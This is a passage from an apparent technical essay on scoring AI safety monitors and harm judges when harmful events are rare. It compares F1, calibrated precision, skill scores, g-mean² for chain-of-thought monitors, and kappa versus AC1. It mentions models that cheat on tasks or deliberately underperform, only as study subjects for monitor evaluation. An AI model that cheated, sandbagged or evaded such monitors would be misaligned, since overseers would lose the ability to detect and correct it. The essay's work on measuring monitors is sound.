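The example monitor has an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced test set but 0.018 at its real base rate of 0.01%. A stricter monitor, with a recall of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.0001, has an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced set, no better than flagging everything, but 0.40 at the real base rate. Someone who chose between the two by F1 on balanced data would pick the first, even though almost all of its flags are false in use.

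Another weakness of F1 is that its implied trade-off between misses and false alarms depends on how good the detector is, not on what the operator chose. *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (Flach and Kull, 2015) cites a proof that, for perfectly calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. If the best possible F1 is 0.80, the detector should flag cases with at least a 40% probability of being events. If it is 0.10, the threshold falls to 5%, and a case at the threshold is 19 times as likely to be a false alarm as an event. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures on whether the true probabilities get the best expected score, and on whether the measure either leaves out the costs of errors or accounts for them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both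 criteria.

### Adjusting to a common base rate

The simplest remedy is to calculate what precision would have been at an agreed base rate. Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, call this calibrated precision, although it has nothing to do with the calibration of predicted probabilities. For a reference base rate π₀,

calibrated precision = π₀·recall / ( π₀·recall + (1 − π₀)·FPR )

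This is Bayes' rule from the first section, with π₀ in place of the test set's base rate. Averaging the resulting precision over the events gives calibrated average precision, and using it in the F1 formula gives calibrated F1. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, uses calibrated F1.

For the original ten-case ranking, recall at the three events is 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the FPR is 1/7, 3/7 and 6/7. With π₀ = 1%, the calibrated precisions are 0.023, 0.015 and 0.012. Their average is 0.017, only slightly above the chance level of 0.01, whereas the unadjusted average of 0.411 looked reasonably good against a chance level of 0.30.

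An older method deletes cases at random until the test set has the desired base rate, then repeats this many times and averages the results. On credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, Siblini and colleagues found that their formula gave almost the same values as this method without the repeated sampling.

Siblini and colleagues calibrated precision-based metrics to a reference base rate (π₀) of 50% on four datasets with base rates below 1%. The resulting model rankings were closer to those from AUROC than to those from the original metrics. Researchers comparing published results can use any π₀ they agree on, but a realistic one preserves the emphasis on false alarms. To estimate performance in deployment, Siblini and colleagues recommend setting π₀ to the lowest base rate the operator expects, which gives the worst case.

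Adjusting for the base rate cannot add information that the test set lacks. A test with 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events, adjusted to a base rate of 0.01%, gives a calibrated average precision of 1 if every event outranks every non-event. If a single non-event outranks all the events, the score falls to about 0.05, because that one case now represents a thousandth of all harmless traffic. The formula also assumes that the test's non-events resemble those in actual use, which the hijacked-agent study showed to be a strong assumption.

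Flach and Kull propose a different remedy. They argue that it makes no sense to average precision arithmetically when F1 combines it with recall by a harmonic mean, and they rescale both axes:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ( (1 − π)·precision )

recall gain = (recall − π) / ( (1 − π)·recall )

Flagging everything then has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any base rate. Straight lines between points are valid, as on an ROC plot, and the area under the curve is related to the expected F1 on the rescaled axis. Flach and Kull ranked 30 models on each of 886 tasks, and the best model by this area differed from the best model by AUPRC in 24% of the tasks.

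For very rare events, however, the rescaling hides important differences. Precision gain simplifies to 1 − FPR/recall, which doesn't depend on the base rate. The example monitor has a precision gain of 0.989 and a recall gain of 0.99999, both close to the perfect score of 1, although fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. For this reason, Siblini and colleagues call the area under the precision-recall-gain curve hardly usable in extremely imbalanced settings. Calibrated average precision is more practical for most safety monitors.

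### Different software, different values

AUPRC can depend on the software used to calculate it, even on the same data. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten tools that researchers had used in an estimated total of more than 3,000 published studies. For one classifier of immune cells, the tools gave six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first, tenth or last, depending on the tool and its settings. Most of the tools gave identical values for AUROC.

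Much of the disagreement comes from how the tools connect the points on the curve, especially when many cases have the same score. Average precision uses steps, and some other methods use a curve that follows the precision expected if tied cases were ordered at random. Several tools draw straight lines, which can greatly overstate the area. In an example from Davis and Goadrich, the curve is built from a single point at recall 0.02 and precision 1, on data with 433 events and 56,164 non-events. The correct area is 0.031, but straight lines give 0.50.

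This can easily happen with safety monitors, since many return only yes or no. The example monitor's curve has only one real point, at a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.0089. Its average precision is 0.008, but a tool that draws a straight line to that point from a recall of 0 and a precision of 1 would report 0.45. The Python library scikit-learn can produce either number, depending on which function the researcher calls.

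Chen and colleagues advise against joining points on the curve with straight lines, and ask researchers to state the tool, its version and the method. They also recommend reporting results from more than one method where possible. A yes/no monitor has only one threshold, so the area under the curve adds nothing to the precision and recall at that threshold, and those two numbers do not depend on the software.

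## Which skill scores keep their meaning as events become rarer?

A monitor that returns only yes or no gives the evaluator a single two-by-two table to score. Meteorologists have argued about how to score such tables since 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published three months of tornado forecasts. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, revisit that dispute to decide how forecasters should score rare and severe events.

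| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Not forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, an accuracy of 96.6%. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. That August, a letter in *Science* made much the same point. The problem is now called the accuracy paradox.

Finley's forecasts were still much better than chance. G. K. Gilbert, who replied the same year, calculated how many tornadoes a forecaster would hit by making the 100 tornado forecasts at random. Since 51 of the 2,803 cases were tornadoes, a random forecaster would hit 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8. Finley hit 28, over 15 times as many. A skill score includes this comparison, so that random forecasts score zero.

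### The Heidke and Peirce scores

Let a be the number of hits, b false alarms, c misses, d correct rejections and n the total. Random forecasts with the same number of "yes" answers would be right in

[(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n

cases on average. For Finley this is 2,655.6, so he was right 52.4 times more often than chance would explain.

The Heidke skill score divides that surplus by the largest surplus possible if every forecast were right, which is 2,803 − 2,655.6 = 147.4. The result is 0.36. In general,

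Heidke = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

This is the same formula as Cohen's kappa, which researchers use to measure agreement between two judges. It also measures the reduction in errors compared with random forecasts. Random forecasts would have made 147.4 errors and Finley made 95, which is 36% fewer.

The Peirce skill score has the same numerator but a different idea of perfection. A perfect forecaster would have forecast 51 tornadoes, not 100, and random forecasts with 51 "yes" answers would be right 2,702.9 times. The perfect forecaster therefore beats chance by only 100.1, and Finley's 52.4 is 52% of that. The algebra simplifies to

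Peirce = a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) = recall − FPR

Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a different score in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884), according to a contemporary quoted by Ebert and Milne. The score is the share of cases that an infallible forecaster would have handled if someone who knows nothing about the future had guessed the rest. The guesser is as likely to say "tornado" before a quiet day as before a tornado, so subtracting the FPR from recall leaves only the infallible forecaster's share. Finley's table is what we would expect if the infallible forecaster had handled 52% of cases and the guesser had said "tornado" in 5.5% of the others.

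| Score | Finley | 100 random tornado forecasts | No tornado forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.38 | 0 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

Of the scores listed below accuracy in the table, only F1 doesn't give random forecasts zero. Its chance value depends on the base rate and the number of flags, so the reader has to work it out for each dataset.

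### Two ways for an event to become rarer

An event can become rarer because it happens less often or because someone defines it more strictly. Skill scores behave differently in each case, and much of the disagreement about these scores comes from confusing the two cases.

Suppose a developer improves a model so that it deceives its users a tenth as often, but the remaining deceptions are just as easy to spot. The monitor's recall and FPR stay the same, and so does its Peirce score. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call a score base-rate independent if it can be written using only recall and FPR. They argue that skill should not depend on the number of events, because the forecaster cannot control that number. The Heidke score does depend on the base rate. With a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, it is 0.89 when half the cases are events, 0.62 when 1% are,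 and 0.017 at the example monitor's base rate of 0.01%.

Now suppose the developer switches from counting every harmful reply to counting only those that could cause serious injury. The monitor's task is then different and probably harder, so its recall may fall. If recall falls, the Peirce score falls too, even though its formula doesn't contain the base rate.

When weather forecasters raise the amount of rain that counts as heavy, heavy rain becomes a rarer event. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) examined 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir, an observatory in Scotland. As they raised the threshold, recall fell towards zero, and the Peirce score fell with it. Accuracy rose towards 1, as it does even for random forecasts. They showed mathematically that the Heidke score and several related scores also shrink to zero for any forecasting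 system whose recall does. Good and bad systems therefore approach the same value on each of these measures as events become rarer.

The odds ratio, ad/(bc), instead grew without limit, so an evaluator could conclude from the same forecasts that skill at predicting heavy rain was vanishing or increasing, depending on the score. The odds ratio is also easy to misread. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from an Australian weather research centre, explains Finley's value of 45 as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm, but those odds were 28 to 72. The 45 is the odds of a tornado after Finley forecast one (28/72) divided by the odds after he did not (23/2,680).

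### Measuring the rate of decay

Even if every system's hits decline as events become more extreme, we can compare how quickly they decline. Suppose a share p of cases are events and the forecaster flags the same share. Hits then make up a share p of all cases if the forecasts are perfect, and p² if they are random. Real forecasts usually fall between the two, and for small p their hits are roughly proportional to p raised to some power between 1 and 2.

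The extreme dependency score (EDS) of Stephenson and colleagues turns that power into a number:

EDS = 2·log p / log(a/n) − 1

The score is 1 if the frequency of hits shrinks in proportion to the base rate p, and 0 if it shrinks in proportion to p². At Eskdalemuir, the score settled at about 0.65 for the UK Met Office's forecasts and 0.35 for persistence forecasts, which assume the next six hours will be like the last six. At those values, a tenfold drop in the base rate divides recall by about 1.6 for the Met Office's forecasts and about 3.0 for persistence.

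The next table shows what this implies for other scores, assuming that recall equals p to the power 0.21 (the Met Office's rate of decay) and that there are as many flags as events. EDS is then 0.65 in every row. EDI and SEDI are later versions of EDS.

| Base rate | Recall | Accuracy | Peirce, Heidke and phi | Odds ratio | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.923 | 0.57 | 36 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
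| 1% | 0.38 | 0.988 | 0.37 | 97 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.998 | 0.23 | 399 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.01% | 0.14 | 0.9998 | 0.14 | 1,975 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

EDS has serious flaws, some of which Stephenson and colleagues acknowledged. It uses only the hits and misses, so a forecaster can get a perfect 1 by always predicting the event. It also depends on the base rate. In an example from Ferro and Stephenson, with recall fixed at 0.55 and FPR at 0.05, EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34 when the share of cases that are events rises from 10% to 30%.

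Their remedy starts from the fact that when flags and events are equally common and both are rare, the FPR is close to p. Replacing p with the FPR gives the extremal dependence index:

EDI = (log FPR − log recall) / (log FPR + log recall)

The symmetric version, SEDI, adds terms for the non-events:

SEDI = [log FPR − log recall − log(1 − FPR) + log(1 − recall)] / [log FPR + log recall + log(1 − FPR) + log(1 − recall)]

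Swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" changes EDI but not SEDI. Both scores are zero for random forecasts, depend only on recall and FPR, and approach the same limit as EDS as events become very rare. On the Eskdalemuir forecasts, all three converged to about two thirds.

Ferro and Stephenson insist that forecasters recalibrate before computing either index, which here means moving the threshold until the number of flags equals the number of events. Otherwise the limit can depend on how the amount of over- or underforecasting changes as events become rarer, and the score no longer measures only the rate of decay. Without recalibration, a monitor that flags every event and 90% of non-events also gets an EDI of exactly 1, because log recall is zero. (SEDI is undefined here, as it is whenever any cell of the table is empty.) Since recalibration hides how much a system over- or underforecasts,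 they suggest reporting that separately. The Met Office's raw forecasts predicted about 20% too many events at low rainfall thresholds and about 10% too few above 4 mm.

Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, tested the index on wind forecasts at Croatia's weather service and found that it measured forecast quality consistently for both rare and frequent events. This gives some support for using EDI more widely.

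However, a score that doesn't shrink to zero can make poor performance look acceptable. In the last row of the table, the forecaster misses 86% of events and has an EDI of 0.66. Catching 14% is impressive when random flags would catch one event in 10,000, but it would not reassure anyone who needs the events caught. The limit also leaves out the constant that multiplies the power of p, so two systems with the same rate of decay have the same limit even though one could always catch twice as many events as the other. Ferro and Stephenson acknowledge that this constant may matter too.

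### The case for the Peirce score alone

Ebert and Milne argue instead that a skill score for rare and severe events must meet three conditions, and that only the Peirce score meets them all.

Ebert and Milne's first condition is that a skill score must correct for chance, which rules out accuracy and counts against F1. The second concerns what philosophers call direction of fit. Forecasters have to fit their predictions to the world, rather than the world to their predictions, so Ebert and Milne conclude that a skill score should take the numbers of events and non-events as fixed and measure what share of each the forecaster got right. Recall and FPR do this, but precision takes the flags as fixed and measures what share of them were correct.

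This counts against F1 and cosine similarity, which combine precision and recall. It also counts against phi, the geometric mean of the Peirce score and its mirror image (precision minus the share of unflagged cases that are events). For Finley's forecasts, the Peirce score is 0.52 and its mirror image is 0.27. Ebert and Milne call the Heidke score incoherent. Its best possible result has no errors, but it corrects that result for chance using the forecaster's actual number of flags, and a perfect forecaster would usually have issued a different number.

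The last condition is that misses should count for more than false alarms. Ebert and Milne compare two forecasts that each have 5 hits, 500 correct rejections and 6 errors. Forecast A has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and forecast B has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. The Peirce score is 0.82 for A and 0.50 for B, whereas the Heidke score is 0.62 for both.

The choice of score can affect decisions such as when to issue an avalanche warning. Ebert and Milne discuss a method that forecasts an avalanche if at least k of the most similar past days had one. In Swiss data, where avalanches occurred on 7% of days, the Peirce score was highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. In Scottish data, with a base rate of 20%, the Peirce score was highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. Choosing k by the Peirce score therefore leads to more warnings, including more false ones, and fewer missed avalanches.

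The weak point in the argument is how the Peirce score weights errors. Each miss lowers the score by 1 divided by the number of events, and each false alarm lowers it by 1 divided by the number of non-events. For the example monitor, one miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms. That ratio depends only on the base rate, not on how bad a miss is. Ebert and Milne concede that the same weighting would be a liability for events that are severe but common.

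Suppose a change to the example monitor catches one more event and adds 9,000 false alarms. Its Peirce score rises from 0.890 to 0.891, although reviewers now have to read 9,001 more sessions to find one more deception. Ebert and Milne say that how much overforecasting is too much depends on the event and on how people respond to warnings. They reject precision even as a tiebreaker between equally skilful forecasts. This makes sense for measuring a forecaster's skill, but an operator with a limited number of reviewers can't ignore precision.

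Their claim that only the Peirce score qualifies is also incomplete, because their list of scores doesn't include EDS, EDI or SEDI. SEDI arguably meets all three conditions, since it is zero for random forecasts, depends only on recall and FPR, and is higher for forecast A than for forecast B (0.94 against 0.82). The better argument for the Peirce score is its simplicity. A value of 0.89 means that the monitor flags events 89 percentage points more often than non-events, whereas SEDI is a ratio of logarithms and can't be read so directly.

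For a fixed definition of the event, the Peirce score is usually a more useful summary of recall and FPR than SEDI. SEDI is more useful for studying how performance changes as the definition becomes stricter, for instance when an evaluator has many minor harms to test on and wants to know how quickly detection worsens as harms become more severe.

### The example monitor under each score

The table below gives each score for the example monitor and for a recalibrated version that flags only 100 sessions. We assume that 40 of those are events, about as many as we would expect if the monitor's scores for events and non-events were normally distributed with equal spread.

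| Score | Original (10,089 flags) | Recalibrated (100 flags) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.9999 | Share of all sessions the monitor gets right |
| SEDI | 0.97 | 0.84 | How slowly hits dwindle as events become rarer, if recalibrated |
| Peirce | 0.89 | 0.40 | Difference between the shares of events and non-events flagged |
| Phi | 0.09 | 0.40 | Correlation between flags and events |
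| F1 | 0.018 | 0.40 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Heidke | 0.017 | 0.40 | Reduction in errors compared with random flags |

The original monitor's scores range from 0.017 to 0.99 without contradicting each other. The lowest, Heidke, compares the monitor's errors with those of random flagging. Placing 10,089 flags at random would catch about one event and produce 10,187 errors. The monitor catches 90 events but makes 10,009 errors, only 1.7% fewer. Heidke is low because almost all the errors in both cases are false alarms.

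After recalibration, Peirce, phi, F1 and Heidke all equal 0.40. When the number of flags equals the number of events, precision equals recall and these scores differ little. They differ for the original monitor because it flags 101 times as many sessions as there are events.

The scores also rank the two versions differently. Peirce and SEDI are higher for the original, which finds 90 events, while phi, F1 and Heidke are higher for the recalibrated one, which finds 40 but has a precision of 0.40 instead of 0.0089. The right choice depends on how many sessions people can review. The original's SEDI of 0.97 needs particular care because that version overforecasts heavily. The recalibrated version's 0.84 is closer to what Ferro and Stephenson intended. If a monitor returns only yes or no, nobody can recalibrate it, and its SEDI only summarises recall and FPR.

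### g-mean² and the monitoring of reasoning

A close relative of the Peirce score has become common in AI safety. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) announced a set of tests of how well this works. The accompanying paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores them with

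g-mean² = recall × (1 − FPR)

where 1 − FPR is the true negative rate, the share of non-events that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. Multiplying out the formula shows that g-mean² equals the Peirce score plus FPR × (1 − recall). The extra term is tiny when the FPR is low, so the example monitor has a g-mean² of 0.891 and a Peirce score of 0.890. Unlike the Peirce score, though, g-mean² isn't zero for random flags. It is 0.25 for a monitor that flags half of all cases at random.

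Guan and colleagues ruled out F1 because they wanted to compare models that misbehave at different rates. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post defending their choice, uses the example of five models that cheat on between 1% and 90% of tasks, and a monitor with a recall and true negative rate of 0.99 on all of them. F1 is 0.99 for the model that cheats most and 0.66 for the one that cheats least (the post gives 0.33, but its formula gives 0.66). F1 would therefore make the best-behaved model look the hardest to monitor. G-mean², the product of recall and true negative rate, is 0.98 for all five.

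This is a good reason to use g-mean² to compare how much different models reveal in their reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) used it to track a model through training. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether training models to reason more briefly makes them harder to monitor. Neither comparison depends on how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

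The same property makes g-mean² a poor guide to how many flags will be correct. The table shows five monitors applied to a million sessions with 100 events.

| Recall | FPR | g-mean² | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 9,999 | 0.0098 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 9,999 | 0.0089 |
| 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 199,980 | 0.0004 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.00 |

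The monitor with the highest g-mean² has a precision below 1%. Cutting the FPR from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises precision from 0.0089 to 0.47 but g-mean² by only 0.009. The last two rows use an example from *CoT monitorability*, which warns that monitors with equal g-mean² can differ greatly in how many events they miss. At this base rate, they differ even more in false alarms.

In practice, g-mean² often mostly reflects recall. Guan and colleagues note that their monitors' true negative rates are often close to 1. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, reports true negative rates at or near 1 for every model it tested, so the differences in g-mean² came mainly from recall. For rare events, "near 1" is too vague, because a true negative rate of 0.99 produces a hundred times as many false alarms as one of 0.9999.

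Recall is hard to measure in some of these tests. In an intervention test, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint pointing to one answer, and check whether the monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the hint influenced its answer. Some answers would have matched the hint anyway, and nobody knows which. Suppose the hint raises the share of matching answers from 20% to 50%. At least 30 of every 50 matching answers, or 60%, are due to the hint. A monitor that flags 45% of the matching answers gets an adjusted recall of 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and one that flags 60% or more gets 1.

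This adjustment becomes unreliable when the hint has little effect. If the hint raised the share only from 20% to 21%, flagging one matching answer in 21 would be enough for perfect recall, and the apparent effect might be chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that such noise had produced a misleading result in their original paper. In a test of whether a model deliberately underperforms, g-mean² appeared to fall late in training, but by then the model was hardly underperforming. They now use 60% of the samples for each problem to check that the effect is real and compute the score on the rest. They also report no score if fewer than 10% of problems show an effect or, in tests without an intervention, if there are fewer than three events. Even with three events, recall can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

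Even when recall is well measured, comparing models by g-mean² assumes that their misbehaviour is equally hard to detect. Ferro and Stephenson warn that whatever changes the base rate may also change recall and FPR, as when a forecaster moves from summer storms to winter ones. If a developer trains a model to cheat less, the most obvious cheating may disappear first. The remaining cases would be harder to spot, and g-mean² would fall even if the model's reasoning still revealed each kind of cheating as clearly as before.

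OpenAI plans to publish results from these tests in the documentation for its future reasoning models, and other researchers now use g-mean² to rate the monitors themselves. *OwlSight* (2026) uses it to evaluate monitors on 32,222 queries in 11 categories, with one threshold per monitor across all categories. This is closer to real use than tuning a threshold for each category, but anyone choosing a monitor to deploy also needs to know its precision at the expected base rate.

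## How should agreement between judges be measured when harm is rare?

The scores in the previous sections compare a detector's flags with labels that we assumed were correct. For harmful or deceptive outputs, the labels come from people or from language models acting as judges, and both make mistakes, so researchers often have two judges label the same outputs and measure how well they agree. If harm is rare, the result depends heavily on which measure they use.

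Suppose two judges read the same 1,000 outputs. Each flags 10 as harmful, but they have only 5 flags in common.

| | Judge B flags | Judge B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Judge A does not flag | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The judges agree on 990 outputs, so their raw agreement is 0.99. Cohen's kappa, which has the same formula as the Heidke skill score, is 0.49. Gwet's AC1, a newer coefficient that also corrects for chance, is 0.99. Positive agreement, the probability that one judge flags an output that the other has flagged, is 0.50.

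### The kappa paradox

Kappa and AC1 both equal (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), but they define chance agreement differently. Kappa uses the agreement expected if both judges flagged outputs at random at their observed rates, which here is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802. Agreement could exceed chance by at most 0.0198, and it exceeded chance by 0.0098, so kappa is 0.49. If each judge had flagged 500 outputs and they had still disagreed on 10, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.98.

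Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa, known as the kappa paradox, in 1990. They also described a second paradox, in which kappa rises when the judges differ in how often they flag outputs, but the effect is small for rare events. If judge A flagged 5 outputs and judge B flagged those 5 and 10 others, raw agreement would still be 0.99 and kappa would rise only from 0.495 to 0.496.

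de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, explain the main paradox with an example from medicine. Two doctors compare pairs of X-rays from 46 patients to see whether joint damage has progressed. They agree on 38 patients when they know which X-ray came first, and on 38 when they don't. Kappa is 0.45 in one case and 0.63 in the other, because the doctors report progression in 80% of patients when they know the order but in only 37% when they don't.

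According to de Vet and colleagues, kappa measures how well raters can tell the cases in a particular sample apart, so it depends on how much those cases vary. They compare it to a scale with an error of half a kilogram, which is good enough for weighing adults but not babies. A doctor with one patient usually wants to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis. To answer that, they recommend reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings:

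positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Here a is the number of cases that both judges flag, d is the number that neither flags, and b and c are the numbers that only one or the other flags. In the table above, negative agreement is 0.995 and positive agreement is 0.50. Positive agreement has the same formula as F1, with one judge's labels in place of the true labels.

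When d is much larger than the other counts, kappa almost equals positive agreement. The low kappa in the example is therefore not misleading, because the judges do disagree on half of each other's flags.

### What AC1 assumes about chance

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to avoid the paradox. In AgreeStat's chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every rating as if it could be a guess. Gwet assumes instead that judges guess only on hard cases, and that a guess is equally likely to be yes or no. Judges would then agree by chance on half of the hard cases.

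Since nobody can observe which cases are hard, AC1 estimates their share as 4f(1 − f), where f is the average share of cases that the judges flag. The estimate is 1 when they flag half of all cases, as pure guessing would on average, and 0 when they flag none or all. Gwet reasons that judges who put every case in one category must not be guessing. In the example, f is 0.01, so the estimated share of hard cases is 0.0396 and chance agreement is half that, 0.0198. AC1 is then (0.99 − 0.0198) / (1 − 0.0198) = 0.99.

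AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2f(1 − f), where f is the judges' average flagging rate. Vach and Gerke (2023) object in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that this is the probability that two independent judges who both flag at rate f would disagree. AC1 therefore rises as flags become rarer at a fixed level of raw agreement, even though high agreement becomes more likely by chance. In their example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and agree on only 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76 while kappa is −0.11.

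The same thing happens with rare harm. The next table varies how many of their 10 flags the two judges have in common.

| Flags in common | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |

Two judges who never flag the same output still have an AC1 of 0.98. Gwet's assumptions also conflict with the data in the example. If the judges guessed on 3.96% of outputs and both said "harmful" on a quarter of those, guessing alone would produce about 10 shared flags, but they share only 5. In general, the assumptions can fit the data only if positive agreement is at least 1 − f, or 0.99 here.

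AC1 still has defenders. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a 2013 study that Gwet co-wrote, favoured AC1 because it stayed closer to raw agreement. For one personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, but the lowest kappa was 0.565, while the lowest AC1 was 0.757. On Landis and Koch's widely used verbal scale for kappa, 0.565 is "moderate" and 0.757 is "substantial". However, Vach and Gerke and a review for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, say that researchers should not apply this scale to AC1.

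Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has a separate use, but when harm is rare, it adds almost nothing to raw agreement. Positive agreement is easier to interpret, and kappa has a similar value. It is best to publish all four counts so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

### Reported agreement on safety labels

Several recent safety benchmarks report how well their model judges agree with people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked whether responses broke rules about undesirable behaviour, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) checked for harm in counselling conversations. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers South Asian languages. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and *Intent Laundering* (2026) covers replies to disguised harmful requests. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared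 automated judges with each other.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Judge and human | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Two humans | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Judge and experts | 77.9–86.8%, kappa 0.33–0.39 |
| *IndicSafe* | Judge and humans, by type of prompt | Kappa 0.56–0.71 |
| *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* | Three judges, each against human consensus | Kappa 0.56–0.75 |
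| *Intent Laundering* | Judge and human consensus | 90% |
| *Intent Laundering* | Two humans | 82% |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Pairs of automated safety judges | Kappa 0.47–0.66 |

The highest raw agreement in *MHSafeEval* matches that in *EUDAIMONIA*, but kappa is about half as large in *MHSafeEval*. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 54% in *EUDAIMONIA* and about 79% in *MHSafeEval*, so one class must have made up most of the *MHSafeEval* sample.

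Averages can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. In the psychosis study, a majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, slightly below that of the best single judge. Its kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for whether a reply embellished what the user had said to 0.97 for whether it failed to refer the user to help.

*Intent Laundering* reports raw agreement instead of kappa because most responses were in one class. This avoids the paradox, but a judge that always chose the larger class would also have high raw agreement. The paper concludes that its judge agrees with the human consensus more than people agree with each other. However, a consensus of three people is more reliable than one person, so the comparison favours the judge. If each person independently made mistakes on 10% of responses, two people would agree 82% of the time,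 and a fourth person would agree with the majority of the other three 88% of the time. The judge's 90% agreement with the consensus is therefore about what we would expect from one more human.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower values for rare violations by coding agents. Three people labelled 200 agent runs, and the researchers compared their majority verdicts with those of three model judges. Kappa was between −0.02 and 0.01 for unnecessary changes to the computing environment and for excessive use of resources. The researchers attribute this largely to the kappa paradox, since most runs contained neither violation.

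Rarity alone doesn't explain a kappa near or below zero when raw agreement is high. If a judge and the human majority each flagged 2 of the 200 runs, kappa would be 0.49 with one flag in common and −0.01 with none. Such a low kappa therefore suggests that the judge found few or none of the violations that people found. This is weak evidence against the judge because there were so few violations, but it gives no reason to think the judge works. Two of the judges also had kappas near zero on whether agents read the right files, although the benchmark found that every agent failed to do so in over a fifth of code-generation runs.

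Because kappa depends on the base rate, high agreement on a sample with many harmful outputs may not carry over to ordinary use. A judge that correctly labels about 86.7% of harmful outputs and the same share of harmless ones has a kappa of 0.73 against perfect labels when half the outputs are harmful, but 0.011 when 0.1% are.

### Correcting a measured rate of harm

A judge's mistakes also distort the measured rate of harm. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and the judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01. In 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate.

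Comparisons suffer too. If a developer halved the true rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only from 1.18% to 1.09%.

The usual correction is the formula that the auditor used in the first section, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper:

true rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction formula by writing the share flagged as the sum of correct and false flags, recall·π + FPR·(1 − π), and solving for the true rate π. In the example, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, which matches the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating recall and specificity (1 − FPR) from a calibration set of outputs that people have also labelled, and gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

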